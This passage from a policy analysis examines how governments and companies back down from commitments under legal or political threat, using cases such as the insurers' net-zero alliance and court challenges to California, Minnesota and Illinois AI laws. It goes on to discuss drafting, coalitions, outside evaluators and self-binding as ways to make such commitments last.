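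The main objection concerns what Gary's residents would otherwise have wanted. Lukes thinks it is safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, but only if they would not lose their jobs in exchange for cleaner air. In a one-company town, they might reasonably have feared losing them, either because pollution controls would make the steelworks unprofitable or because US Steel would punish the city. Because the company stayed silent, there is no evidence of which they feared. The study therefore shows that a company's reputation can delay a law, but not whether the delay in Gary was anticipatory retreat.

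### The insurers' climate alliance

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance is the closest match for AI companies' safety pledges, because its members made voluntary promises that they could withdraw at any time. The United Nations convened the group in July 2021, and its members promised to cut the emissions associated with the businesses they insured to net zero by 2050.

| Date | Event | Members |
|---|---|---|
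| July 2021 | Eight European insurers and reinsurers found the alliance | 8 |
| Early 2023 | Membership reaches its peak | About 30 |
| 31 March 2023 | Munich Re leaves, followed in April by Zurich and Hannover Re | Slightly under 30 |
| 15 May 2023 | 23 Republican state attorneys general write to members about antitrust law | |
| End of May 2023 | AXA, Allianz, Swiss Re, SCOR, Lloyd's and others have left | About 20 or fewer |
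| July 2023 | The alliance stops requiring members to set and publish targets | |
| April 2024 | The alliance closes, and a UN discussion forum replaces it | |

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The attorneys general suggested that insurers who jointly set emissions targets might in effect be agreeing to turn away customers such as oil companies or charge them more. They asked for documents and gave the insurers about a month to respond. Within two weeks, six of the alliance's eight founders had left, including AXA, which had chaired it.

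Munich Re had left six weeks before the letter, and its chief executive cited "material antitrust risks". Republican attorneys general had begun investigating large American banks over a similar climate alliance in October 2022, so the danger was already visible. The early departures therefore look like anticipatory chill, while the late May departures look like response chill.

The insurers also had a commercial reason to leave. The alliance had published its rules for setting targets in January 2023, and members were due to announce their first targets by the end of July. A company that found its target too expensive might have preferred to cite legal risk as its reason for leaving. But several of the departing insurers, including Allianz and AXA, stayed in a separate UN-convened alliance that set climate targets for their investments. If they had just tired of climate promises, they would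 probably have left both. This was probably anticipatory retreat, and the evidence is about as good as in the Virginia case.

No attorney general appears to have brought an antitrust case against the alliance or any insurer for belonging to it, so no court decided whether its targets were lawful.

The parallel with AI companies is closest for joint promises. Anthropic made its pause commitment on its own, and a company that limits itself without any agreement with its competitors faces little risk under this part of antitrust law. An agreement among several developers to delay their models would be legally riskier, even if safety were its only purpose.

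### Whether giving way prevented a challenge

| Who gave way | What they gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| German coalition, 1976 | Full equality for workers on company boards | Employers sued and lost |
| US car safety regulator, from about 2000 | Rules that forced new technology | Almost no industry lawsuits |
| SEC, 2024 | Scope 3 disclosure | Lawsuits from both sides, then the agency dropped its defence |
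| Gary, until 1962 | An early pollution law | No open fight |
| Insurers, 2023–2024 | Joint climate targets, then the alliance | No antitrust case |

Retreat seems to have worked best when it left opponents little to challenge. Carmakers had no reason to sue over rules that described what they were already doing, and the attorneys general had no reason to sue an alliance that was falling apart. But in both cases the retreat gave up most of the measure's purpose. The SEC gave up much less and its opponents still sued, which fits Jennifer Urban's view in the California case that companies sue regardless.

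Even the apparent successes are uncertain, because nobody knows how many of the threatened challenges would have come. The attorneys general had sent a letter and asked for documents, which costs far less than an antitrust trial. US Steel never said it would fight a clean air law in Gary.

A partial retreat may help an authority win a court case it cannot avoid. The German court upheld the boards law partly because shareholders kept the final say, so the coalition's concession may have saved the rest of the law. Schroeder's results suggest that the court might have accepted a stronger law, but the coalition would have had to risk the whole law to test this.

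Leaving a climate alliance also did not protect companies from claims about their conduct as members. Vanguard, an American investment company, left a net-zero alliance of asset managers in December 2022. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street under antitrust law, citing Vanguard's past membership as evidence.

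## What helps a commitment survive legal and political threats

Giving way early did not reliably prevent a challenge. In the simple decision model, a protection can help an authority keep a commitment by lowering the chance of losing in court (q), the cost of a defence (D), or the chance or size of a punishment (f and F), or by making the weakened version less attractive. Most of the protections proposed for AI rules are supported by one or two cases, and some only by argument.

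### Defending the law in court

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, is the main test of whether a state can defend an AI disclosure law. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the requirement took effect. It argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague.

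California fought the case, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, or on 5 March according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also warned that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*), although a possibility was not enough for an injunction.

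The ruling kept the law in force, and OpenAI and xAI have published summaries. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group on California's side, argues that xAI complied without apparent harm to its business (S.T.O.P. (2026)). The summaries are fairly general. OpenAI's, for example, groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material and data from partners. Still, California has had almost a year of disclosures. Colorado agreed to pause its own case and then replaced its law, and it still has no ruling and no rule in force.

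xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The judges are deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, but their reasoning could affect many other laws.

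xAI wants the court to apply the strictest First Amendment test. If the court agrees and rules broadly, the decision could endanger the disclosure duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so their laws would fall only if other courts found the reasoning persuasive. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten fewer laws. California's supporters think xAI will probably lose, though they are hardly neutral.

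Minnesota's defence of its ban on AI "nudification" tools has gone worse. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect on 1 August 2026. The Justice Department backed xAI, even though the White House had said it would not target laws that protect children and Minnesota gave child sexual abuse material as a reason for the ban. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. He did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

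On 2 October the Eighth Circuit blocked the ban while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. Minnesota's first victory therefore led to two months of enforcement, and the order gave other states no guidance on how to write a safer law.

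Legal defence can also take years. California passed its children's online design code in 2022, and in January 2026 the state was still asking an appeals court to let the law take effect (Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California’s Internet Safety Injunction* (2026)). Even if a state is sure to win, the technology may have changed by the time it does.

Allies can reduce the burden of defending a commitment. Almost 30 organisations and scholars signed a brief supporting AB 2013. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed its own brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about generative AI (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Such briefs cost the state nothing, and support from a free-speech group may make it harder to portray the law as censorship. The court has not yet ruled, so it is unclear whether this support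 will help.

The evidence that defending a law works is mixed. Australia and Uruguay kept their tobacco laws by defending them against legal challenges, and California has kept AB 2013 so far, but Minnesota cannot enforce its law for now.

### Drafting for the likely challenge

A legislature can lower its chance of losing in court by writing the law with the likely lawsuit in mind. For disclosure laws, drafters need to know which of three standards a court might apply. The table is based on *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

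| Standard | What the state must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law on social media companies' content moderation reports |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Bernal refused to block AB 2013 |
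| *Zauderer* review | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule that shops warn customers about mobile phone radiation |

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what someone says, and laws rarely survive it. The other two standards apply to commercial speech, such as information that helps people choose a product. Most disclosure laws survive review under one of these, *Zauderer*, so the outcome often depends on which standard the court applies.

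How courts will treat required disclosures has become harder to predict. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring disclosures from crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that other subjects are controversial too. Courts have rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. By that reasoning, courts could also reject a required warning about catastrophic AI risk.

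*X Corp. v. Bonta* is a warning for anyone drafting an AI disclosure law. Musk's social media company X challenged a California law that required it to report how it moderated categories of content chosen by the state. The trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but in 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. The judges suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing policies, but California had gone further by making companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" such as hate speech and misinformation. Bernal's ruling on AB 2013 is less reassuring than it looks, because California had also won *X Corp.* at this stage.

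Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect the disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. AB 2013 mostly fits this advice. xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to attack biased training data, but the language it quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill. Bernal gave the quotation little weight because it came from neither the legislators nor the text of the law. If a sponsor had made the same remark, xAI would have had a better argument.

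At least parts of the laws on frontier developers are probably more open to legal challenge than AB 2013. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a requirement that online services report on risks to children, because it made businesses "opine on and mitigate" those risks. Summarizing a developer's catastrophic risk assessment calls for similar judgment. The duty to publish a safety framework looks safer, since it resembles a duty to publish an existing policy. A state could also argue that a developer assessing its own model is describing a product, whereas a social media company defining hate speech is judging what other people say.

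A severability clause limits the damage if a court rejects part of a law, because it states that the rest should stay in force. Courts generally also ask whether the rest can work alone and whether legislators would have wanted it to, so the clause helps most when each duty makes sense without the others. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the appeals court sent the case back so the trial judge could consider whether the remaining provisions could stand.

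In the decision model, the option of passing a weakened version after a defeat added 10.8 to the value of trying. A severability clause takes almost no effort to write and can provide the same benefit without another vote, if the surviving provisions are worth as much as the weakened version. But it offers no protection against a funding cut, because the government making the threat may also object to the surviving provisions.

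Careful drafting becomes retreat when the new text no longer serves the measure's purpose. Suppose legislators want to find out whether a hiring system discriminates. They could replace a vague duty to "assess bias" with a duty to publish selection rates for different groups, calculated by a set method. The published rates would be factual and would still reveal the problem. If legislators required only a list of data sources, the law might be easier to defend, but a rejected applicant would learn little about discrimination from the list.

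The distinction is harder to draw when a redraft gives up something minor to protect the rest. Legislators could list what the measure must achieve before the lawyers revise it, then check the new text against that list. The list would also help outsiders judge whether the text became weaker. This is only a suggestion, and a written purpose can become evidence in a lawsuit, as xAI's use of the labour federation's remarks shows.

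Narrow drafting also does not guarantee that a law will survive. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticised Minnesota's ban as not narrowly tailored, and a tighter version might have done better. But the Eighth Circuit gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether the drafting mattered. Comparing AB 2013 with the content moderation law gives some support for careful drafting, though AB 2013 could still lose in court.

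### Acting together and across parties

Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI safety law with almost no opposition, despite Trump's order. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the federal threat, telling Levy, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

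Illinois's law takes most of its duties from California's and New York's, including the published safety framework, but adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of those states requires. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied and explain each deviation. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

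When several states pass similar laws, blocking one of them achieves less. Legislators estimated that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market. A federal lawsuit against Illinois alone would leave developers with most of the same duties elsewhere. Bipartisan support also helps. Republican leaders in Utah and Florida set aside bills after the White House objected, which is harder to do when nearly every Republican has already voted yes. The next majority is also less likely to repeal a law that both parties supported.

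Illinois had another advantage, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a committee that the three states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Large developers wanted federal rules, but similar state laws were better for them than conflicting ones. The trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Since two of the companies with the most reason to object supported the law, its easy passage is weaker evidence that a coalition can resist pressure than it appears from the votes alone.

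Broad support may protect a bill against political pressure before it passes but do little to prevent a lawsuit afterwards. Minnesota's ban passed the Senate unanimously and lost only one vote in the House, but xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the lawsuit. Judges do not consider vote margins when they decide whether a law is constitutional.

Acting together also has drawbacks. New York's bill lost its ban on dangerous releases when the governor moved it closer to California's law. Illinois reduced this problem by treating the other states' laws as a minimum, but its audits only check whether a company obeys the law and the company's own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out that a company could follow its framework fully and still release something risky. Similar laws also share legal weaknesses, so one ruling against disclosure duties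 could damage all three states' laws.

The audits do not begin until 2028. The law survived the political fight over its passage, but it's too early to say whether the audits, its most original part, will survive a lawsuit, a change of government or an act of Congress.

### Removing the lever

A state threatened with a funding cut can try to remove the threat by challenging the condition on the money or finding the money elsewhere. The legal argument is that Congress decides the terms of federal grants, so an agency cannot add a condition that Congress did not authorise. Congress's own power to set conditions is also limited. In 1987 the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but in 2012 the court stopped it from threatening all of a state's existing Medicaid funding to force an expansion of that health programme.

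Courts have divided over conditions that agencies add to grants on their own. In 2017 the Justice Department required cities and states that received certain police grants to cooperate with immigration enforcement. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled in 2018 that Congress had not given the department that power, but the appeals court in New York upheld the conditions in 2020. A state with a good case against an AI condition could therefore still lose, depending partly on where it sued.

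Timing is a bigger problem because courts usually want a definite rule to examine, and the Commerce Department had not published its condition on broadband money when Virginia's legislators shelved their bills. An unfinished threat can frighten legislators for months before anyone can challenge it. States could agree in advance to sue together as soon as a condition appears, which would lower each state's costs. California instead accepted its broadband grant and disputed the conditions, but it remains exposed if the federal government tries to enforce them.

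Outside money can help a commitment survive a threat to funding. In the decision model's example, the authority faced a one-in-ten chance of losing 500. Outside money that covered more than 260 of this loss would make keeping the full measure worthwhile. But a state that covers the loss from its own budget has still lost 500. A state's reserve is more useful as temporary funding. It can keep a broadband project going while the state sues to get the grant back, which weakens a threat of delay. This is of little use to a poor state with nothing to put in a reserve.

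Outside money has helped in tobacco control, where Michael Bloomberg supported Uruguay's defence. In 2015 his foundation and the Gates Foundation also set up a $4 million fund to help poorer countries fight the industry's trade and investment claims. That is about half the usual estimate of the cost of defending one investment claim, so the fund could not have supported many cases alone. Replacing a state's share of a federal grant would cost far more, and no donor appears to have done it for an AI law.

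### Making retreat visible and costly

Authorities and companies may keep a commitment longer if outsiders can see them backing down. Publication gives critics a chance to respond, and having to give reasons makes vague excuses harder to use. But the evidence that this prevents retreat is weak. California's privacy agency debated its cuts in public before making them, and Anthropic published its reasons for dropping its pause commitment. This openness helped outsiders judge the decisions but did not prevent them.

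Publicity can help an opponent, as Drew Liebert feared when the California agency discussed a public report on its legal risks. To avoid this, an agency could publish its reasons when it changes a rule but keep its lawyers' assessment of a pending case confidential. If legal risk contributed to the change, the agency could say so without listing every weakness.

Outside reviewers can catch some retreats that don't show in published documents. For example, a company can keep the same safety framework but run fewer tests, and readers of the framework would not know. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

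OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements it reached in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Reviewers' right to publish matters because a company that can veto a report can also hide that it has weakened its safety measures. A company's right to redact is less dangerous if it is narrow, though readers may be unable to judge what the company has removed. Reviewers could help by stating whether the redactions changed their conclusions. Publication delays could matter more than they seem to, since a warning published after a model's release comes too late to affect the release.

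Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. But examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR is there only because Anthropic agreed to it. A company that feared a government's reaction to a critical report could end the arrangement or narrow the next one, and the assessors might soften their criticism to keep their access. Both programmes are too new to show how the companies will behave under pressure.

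Illinois's audits will be harder to cancel because the law requires them. But an auditor who checks compliance with a framework may find nothing wrong if the company weakened the framework first. A stronger rule would make the auditor compare the new framework with the old one and report any lost protection. Embedded assessors could then look for changes in practice that the company never wrote into the framework.

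There is better evidence that legal duties help a commitment survive than that publicity alone does. California's privacy agency narrowed its rules on automated decisions, but dropping them entirely would have been legally risky because a voter-approved law required them. For companies, however, liability for a published promise can encourage them to promise less, as the fines under SB 53 show.

### Binding oneself in advance

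The theory behind making retreat harder comes largely from the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Jon Elster. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that someone can gain in a negotiation by giving up the freedom to concede. He imagined a house buyer who makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and who forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. If the seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale, the bet gets the buyer a better price.

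Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is more about protecting a person from his own later choices. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them sing. A company might similarly commit to a future pause while it can still think calmly about the risks, before it has a profitable model to release.

In the decision model, with both threats present, the full measure was worth 14 and the weakened version 40. A penalty of more than 26 for retreating would make the authority keep the full measure, but would leave it with an option it values at 14 instead of one it values at 40. That makes sense if, like Ulysses, the authority distrusts the judgment it will have under pressure. Otherwise the penalty helps only if opponents see that threats will fail and stop making them. In this example, the chance of punishment would have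 to fall from 10% to below 4.8% for the full measure to be the better choice.

A public commitment does not always deter opponents. Dario Amodei publicly refused to drop Anthropic's limits on military use, and the government punished the company the next day. Pete Hegseth had also committed himself publicly, by setting a deadline and naming the penalties. Schelling warned that both sides might bind themselves to incompatible positions, leaving neither with an easy way out.

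A legislature also has difficulty binding itself, because it can generally repeal its own law the next year, as Colorado did before its law took effect. A state constitution or a law approved by voters can be harder to change, but a current majority that uses one may mainly be restricting its opponents. Elster made a similar point in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he doubted his earlier comparison between constitutions and individuals who bind themselves.

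The strongest reason for caution is that the commitment may be wrong. Legislators who set a computing threshold today cannot know which models will be dangerous in five years. Anthropic found that it could not measure some of the dangers its thresholds were supposed to detect. If a promise is too rigid, its author may abandon it entirely, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, even though that commitment included an exception for competitors' behaviour.

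A commitment may last longer if it specifies how it can be relaxed. For example, a company could require outside reviewers to confirm that a stated condition has occurred before it makes a temporary exception, and the exception could expire unless they confirm the condition again. This would leave room for new evidence while making it harder for the company to retreat quietly. AI companies have not yet provided a good test of this approach, and a company determined to abandon its commitment could still abolish the procedure.

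### When retreat is the better choice

A state that defends a badly written law instead of retreating can harm other states if it loses. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that an ill-designed statute "may create precedent that makes better statutes harder to sustain". Companies can also use a ruling in disputes on other subjects. They now cite the Supreme Court's 2018 decision on pregnancy centres against warnings about product risks.

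Suppose a state has a law worth 100 and a 60% chance of losing it in court, and a defeat would also bring down similar laws in two other states, worth 100 each. The expected harm to the other states is 120, more than the first state's own law is worth, so that state should probably amend its law before a court rules. If the chance of losing were only 10%, the expected harm to the others would be 20, and the state would have a much better reason to fight.

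A state deciding whether to defend its law in court may err in either direction. It may fight a weak case to satisfy its voters because it does not bear the harm that a defeat would cause elsewhere. It may also abandon a strong case to save money, since it does not receive the benefit of reassuring other states. States could correct for both errors by sharing legal advice and defence costs, but they would need lawyers willing to say which of their laws should be dropped.

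Retreating to avoid a bad precedent works only if opponents cannot easily get the same ruling elsewhere. A company can choose which law to challenge and will often pick the weakest, so repairing that law removes an easy target. But if the company objects to every disclosure duty, as some of California's supporters believe xAI does, it may sue over the next one. At some point a state has to defend the principle that it can require disclosures, preferably with a clear law and good evidence that the disclosures are useful.

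A state that doubts one provision would survive in court can remove it and keep the rest of the law, or replace it with a version that serves the same purpose. It can also delay the provision until a court upholds a similar one elsewhere, as New Zealand did when it waited for Australia's tobacco cases. Delay leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and it works only if another government is willing to defend its law.
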